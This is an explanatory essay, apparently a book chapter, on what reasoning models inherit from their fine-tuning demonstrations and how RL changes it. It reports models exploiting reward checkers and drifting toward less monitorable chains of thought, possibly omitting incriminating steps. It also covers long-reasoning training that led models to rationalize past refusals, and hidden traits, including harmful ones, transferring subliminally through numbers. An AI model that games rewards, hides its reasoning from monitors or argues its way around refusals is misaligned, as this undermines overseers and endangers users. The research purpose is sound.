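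Removing the opportunity to cheat is often simpler. Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks stricter, which cut the average exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged. Those models had finished training, so the result doesn't show what they would have learned from RL in the stricter environment. Gupta and Joshi describe a test during RL in which training a judge to reject known tricks prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, though newly discovered tricks could still fool it up to 31% of the time.

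A correct reward may not help much if it comes late or only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every ten steps was enough for runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Checking demonstrations against the true goal is therefore worthwhile before SFT, when the developer has to do it only once.

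## What the model inherits from its demonstrator

Even an honest, correct demonstration can teach a model more than its author intended. The model picks up the text's layout and language, the demonstrator's reasoning habits, shortcuts that work only on the training tasks, and sometimes other unintended traits.

The calculation for exploits roughly predicts what RL will do with each of these inherited features. At the optimum with a drift penalty, two responses that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had before RL. RL should therefore strengthen features that help the model earn reward, remove those that hinder it, and leave the rest alone. Real runs can depart from this, especially when the penalty is weak.

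### English, Chinese and the first person

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single response. *DeepSeek-R1* traces this to the base model's pretraining text, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward depended only on the answer and the tags, so switching languages partway through a solution didn't lower it.

DeepSeek used the warm start to correct R1-Zero's language mixing. It filtered out solutions that mixed languages and prompted DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while the demonstrations used "I" because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. The finished R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, so this feature survived the later training. DeepSeek warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

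The choice of language was less durable. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the reasoning gradually became less consistent in language during RL, even though the model had learned from cleaned-up demonstrations. DeepSeek prevented this by adding a language reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 25 words in a 500-word solution to an English problem are Chinese, the language reward is 0.95. That is only 0.05 below the maximum, but GRPO amplifies small differences. When all 16 rollouts for a problem are correct, the language reward alone determines the advantages, so the update favors solutions that stay in one language.

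With the language-consistency reward, the language stayed consistent throughout training, but programming scores were slightly lower. The lower scores suggest that mixing languages may have helped the model a little, which would explain why the mixing returned during RL. It could also have returned through random drift, since the ordinary reward did not favor consistent language. Either way, demonstrations alone did not keep the reasoning in one language.

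The reward didn't fully remove the influence of pretraining. DeepSeek reports that R1 may reason and answer in English even when a question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Reasoning that people can check

Readable reasoning helps developers as well as users, because developers check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it is cheating or planning something harmful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides what a human checker needs into legibility, which means a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which means the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. R1-Zero's mixed languages are a fairly mild failure of legibility, because someone who is bilingual or has a translation program could still follow the reasoning. Failures of coverage are a much harder problem, because a checker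 can't read reasoning that the model never wrote down.

DeepSeek's demonstrations, which people and language models had rewritten to sound natural, clearly improved legibility but may not have improved coverage. Neither legibility nor coverage measures faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A checker could find R1's first-person reasoning easier to read than R1-Zero's without learning any more from it.

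Long RL could also undo the legibility that a warm start provides. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models may drift away from legible reasoning as developers scale up RL and rely less on human data. It also warns that rewarding good-looking answers can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. DeepSeek tried to limit this by applying its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, but its safety reward also covered the reasoning. That could make the reasoning safer, but it could also teach the model to leave out incriminating steps.

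OpenAI's results on the effect of training are mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when asked to, and that this ability fell quickly with more post-training. This is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that RL and model-generated data can both increase this control. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

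The November finding is relevant to both stages of a warm-started run, since many demonstrations are model-generated and RL follows SFT on them. It doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RL, because developers also use model-generated data in other stages of training. A direct test would measure control over the reasoning in the same base model after SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL.

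### Habits of reasoning

DeepSeek wanted its demonstrations to start with an attempt to understand the problem, followed by detailed reasoning with reflection and verification. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found much the same structure in the finished model. R1 defines the goal, breaks the problem down to reach a first answer, and then re-examines the problem several times before finishing.

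R1-Zero had already learned to check its work without demonstrations, and the demonstrations were edited versions of its solutions, so this pattern did not originate in them. The warm start probably made the pattern more regular. Comparing the structure of R1-Zero's solutions with that of Dev1's would show how much.

The pattern also has a drawback. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often returns to versions of the problem it has already examined, which they call rumination. For each problem, accuracy peaks at a certain length of reasoning and then falls. RL that rewards correct answers should discourage reasoning long enough to cause mistakes, but it should do little to remove repetition that only wastes tokens.

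Models from other developers can reason quite differently. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning resembles R1's, while that of OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. In the experiment with three demonstrators, including a DeepSeek and a gpt-oss model, the trained models reached similar final scores but may still have reasoned in different ways. That difference would matter to a developer who needs to read the reasoning or pay for every token.

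In the Countdown experiments, RL strengthened two of the demonstrated behaviors, backtracking and verification, while two others faded. Demonstrations with wrong answers worked as well as demonstrations with right ones. In tool-use training, the number of tool calls during RL stayed close to the pattern in the demonstrations.

A model can also learn only part of its demonstrator's behavior. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on a larger model's attempts at WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must find and buy a product that meets a request. The larger model, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded 53.1% of the time, but the small models' success rates fell from 24–43% before training to 15–19% after it. The small models kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns, without buying anything, evidently because they had learned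 how the larger model searched but not when to stop.

RL would probably correct this particular habit. An endless search earns no reward, and at a success rate of 15%, about 73% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one successful purchase to reinforce. Zeng and colleagues didn't run RL on WebShop, so this is only a prediction.

### Shortcuts that work only in training

Another experiment did include RL, on a different test in which an agent handles airline and retail customers. The agent has to follow a company's written policy while talking to a simulated user and changing records in a database. The experiment compared an ordinary warm start on the larger model's attempts with one based on critiques of the small model's own mistakes.

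The small model attempted each task, and Gemma 4 31B critiqued every step. Suppose the agent cancels a booking without checking whether the fare allows it. The reviewer explains that the policy requires the check, then writes the step the agent should have taken. The training example keeps the mistaken cancellation, adds a message marking it as wrong, and trains the model to produce the explanation and the corrected step. Correct steps stay in the data at a tenth of the weight. After training, the agent works without critiques.

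Zeng and colleagues then trained three versions of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B with the same 300 steps of GRPO. The first column of results shows each version's success on the evaluation tasks before RL.

| Start | Success before RL | Reward during RL | Held-out success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8% | Lower than with the larger model's attempts | Baseline |
| The larger model's attempts | 53.3% | Higher than for the original model | About the same as baseline |
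| Critiques of its own mistakes | 60.3% | – | About five points above baseline |

The ordinary warm start raised the training reward but gave no lasting advantage on new tasks. The model that started from critiques matched the original model's best held-out result after only about 60 steps.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that imitation taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that RL then amplified them. Both warm starts used the same tasks as RL, so a memorized sequence of steps for a particular customer would earn reward in training but be useless elsewhere. Qian and colleagues suspected something similar when their warm-started tool-using models earned more reward in training but did worse on outside tests.

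This explanation is plausible but untested. One could easily check it by training on demonstrations of half the tasks and running RL on the other half. If memorized solutions are the problem, the gap between training reward and held-out success should shrink.

The comparison also gives the critiques some advantages. The reviewer could see the correct actions and the grading criteria, and removing this information lowered success after SFT by an average of 7.5 points across three models. The critique-trained model also began RL seven points ahead of the one that had imitated the larger model. It ended about five points ahead, so RL may have preserved a lead that it did nothing to create. And all of this comes from a single small model on one benchmark. (The "base" in the paper is the unmodified student, which was almost certainly post-trained.)

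Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a warm start by its reward curve alone. Reward rises whether RL is strengthening a shortcut or improving the model's general ability, and only testing on unseen tasks can distinguish the two.

### What happens to other abilities

SFT on one subject can make a model worse at others. In Bansal and colleagues' runs, SFT lowered scores on general tests by four to eight points, while direct RL barely lowered them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites Huan and colleagues, who similarly found that RL on mathematics carried over to other fields better than SFT did. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that the benefits of RL spread unevenly and that rarer tasks needed their own training.

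In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons stopped SFT too early. They fine-tuned true base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, had gained little in programming and science, and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved in all four areas.

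During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), scores on several tests fell before they recovered, and responses tended to be longest when scores were lowest. Early in training, the model wrote long responses that kept exploring unproductive approaches. Later its responses became shorter and more accurate. A developer who stopped training at the low point would conclude that SFT damages a model.

Repeating training problems seems to be part of what helps. With the number of updates and batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 problems led to 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass over all 20,480 problems led to 48.0% and 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased.

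This advice conflicts with the experiments in which more SFT left less for RL to improve. Both can be right, because Ren and colleagues measured models after SFT alone, while Kang and colleagues found that repeated demonstrations raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL. The best checkpoint for general ability may therefore not be the best starting point for RL.

The kind of demonstration mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes over each of four sets of about 20,000 examples.

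| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short solutions written by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
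| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The short human solutions, many of which skip steps, lowered every score in the table. Earlier studies of how well SFT generalizes often used this kind of data, so some of them may have measured the effect of poor demonstrations. The model also has to be strong enough to benefit from demonstrations. On the same mathematics demonstrations, the 8-billion and 4-billion-parameter models improved less than the largest one, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. This smallest model kept writing long responses, which suggests that it had copied the length of the reasoning without the substance.

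Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same base model and problems, for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results for general abilities were mixed. But the two methods used different amounts of computation, and only SFT trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the comparison is weak evidence that SFT is better. It is still good evidence against a general rule that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes.

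RL can also recover some of what a warm start appears to lose. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1-Zero scored 30.3%, while Dev1 (the base model after the warm start) scored 17.8%. RL on reasoning then raised the score to 28.2%. Problems in mathematics and logic are unlikely to have taught the model many new facts, so it had probably kept the knowledge but temporarily become worse at using it. RL can also damage other abilities, as the collapse of the safety score in Jin and colleagues' direct run showed.

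### Structure or content

The Countdown row is the most surprising in the table because its demonstrations contain only basic arithmetic, yet they raised the AIME score by 27 points and also improved programming and science. Demonstrations of real mathematics without the long reasoning added only 2.3 points on AIME. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model inherits mostly the procedure of trying something, checking it and backtracking.

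Long reasoning about programming also transferred to mathematics. After training on 20,000 programming demonstrations, a model scored 60.3% on AIME 2024, close to the 66.0% reached with mathematics demonstrations. On LiveCodeBench it scored 66.9%, well above the 55.1% with mathematics demonstrations. The subject of the demonstrations mattered, but much less than whether they contained long reasoning.

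As the pretraining view would predict, the procedure is useful only to a model that knows enough to apply it. For InternLM2.5-20B, a larger base model that was weaker at reasoning, Countdown raised the AIME score from 1.7% to only 2.3%, while mathematics demonstrations raised it to 16.7%. Qwen3 had presumably learned the mathematics in pretraining, so it only had to learn from the puzzles how to use it.

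The content of demonstrations becomes essential when the model lacks a fact that it cannot find by searching. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to do medical calculations from patients' notes. One kind of question asks for the dose of one drug equivalent to a dose of another, which requires knowing the conversion. The table compares these questions with questions about physical measurements, such as those calculated from height and weight.

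| Training | Dose conversion | Physical measurements | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Direct RL | 7.5% | 86.3% | 41.3% |
| SFT only | 75.0% | 49.2% | 37.8% |
| SFT, then RL | 80.0% | 81.3% | 52.0% |

Direct RL was very effective, but only where the model already had the knowledge. About 2,000 worked examples taught the model the missing conversions, and the model retained them through RL. Across seven kinds of question, the model's pass@12 before training explained 91% of the variation in how much direct RL helped. This supports the success-rate view, though seven data points is a small sample.

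RL after the warm start didn't extend this knowledge to new material. The model improved most on questions whose formulas had appeared in training, and o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, kept a clear lead on many of the other questions. Lin and colleagues also say that the warm start made the reasoning better structured and easier to interpret than direct RL did.

### Traits nobody meant to teach

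Training on Ren and colleagues' mathematics demonstrations made models more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the demonstrations contained none. All three base models they tested answered a substantially larger share of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect, so the reasoning itself seems to be responsible.

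The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long reasoning, a model might begin with a warning, justify the answer as educational, and then give harmful details. Such rationalizations appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training without the long reasoning and 6.3% before any training. Across the checkpoints of the long-reasoning run, their frequency rose and fell almost exactly with how often harmful requests succeeded.

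Ren and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations taught the model to keep looking for a way past every obstacle, and that it came to treat refusals as obstacles too. If so, the persistence that helped with programming and science also weakened safety. Their experiment ended with SFT, but subsequent RL with a reward for correct mathematics would not encourage the model to refuse again, and it might strengthen the persistence further.

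A safety reward should help but may not be enough. In R1's final stage of RL, DeepSeek used one based on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Marjanović and colleagues still found R1 more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to give harmful information. The two models share a base but differ in much of their later training, so the demonstrations are only one possible cause of this difference.

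A model can pick up traits from demonstrations that show no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls. Broadly harmful behavior transferred too, and traits also transferred through code or written reasoning. Transfer generally failed when the two models had different base models.

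A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output shifts by about JΔ, where J describes how the output depends on the weights. A small step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and Δ is

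η Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = η |JΔ|²

If the student and teacher began with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves it away from the teacher's weights and usually moves it towards them. This argument doesn't hold if they began with different weights.

Many warm starts are therefore fairly safe from this effect, because the demonstrator comes from another company. But developers also train models on the outputs of related models. R1's 600,000 reasoning examples came from Dev2, and DeepSeek used them to fine-tune the base model it had made Dev2 from. Filtering for correct and readable solutions wouldn't remove a hidden trait, though it is unknown whether one passed between these models.

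The experiments on subliminal learning used SFT, so they don't show what happens to an inherited trait during later RL. By the odds calculation, a trait that doesn't affect the reward should survive. It might also become more common by accident, if the responses that express it happen to earn reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in RL make a trait more common. Applying this method to runs that differ only in their demonstrator would show which inherited traits RL amplifies.

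### Inheritance without a demonstrator

Direct RL avoids the demonstrator's shortcuts and quirks, but the model still inherits habits from its pretraining text. For example, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python that it couldn't run. RL strengthened the Python habit even when the rewards were random.

Some of the text that base models learn from was generated by other models. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the base model may have acquired knowledge from those answers indirectly. R1-Zero, the best-known model trained without demonstrations, started from this base model, so it may have learned partly from OpenAI's models.

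A warm start lets the developer choose and inspect what the model imitates. DeepSeek had people check its few thousand demonstrations, which nobody could do for the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. Reviewers can catch mixed languages, missing steps and visible cheating. They are much less likely to catch a shortcut that looks like competent work, and they can't be relied on to catch a demonstrator's preference hidden in a list of numbers.
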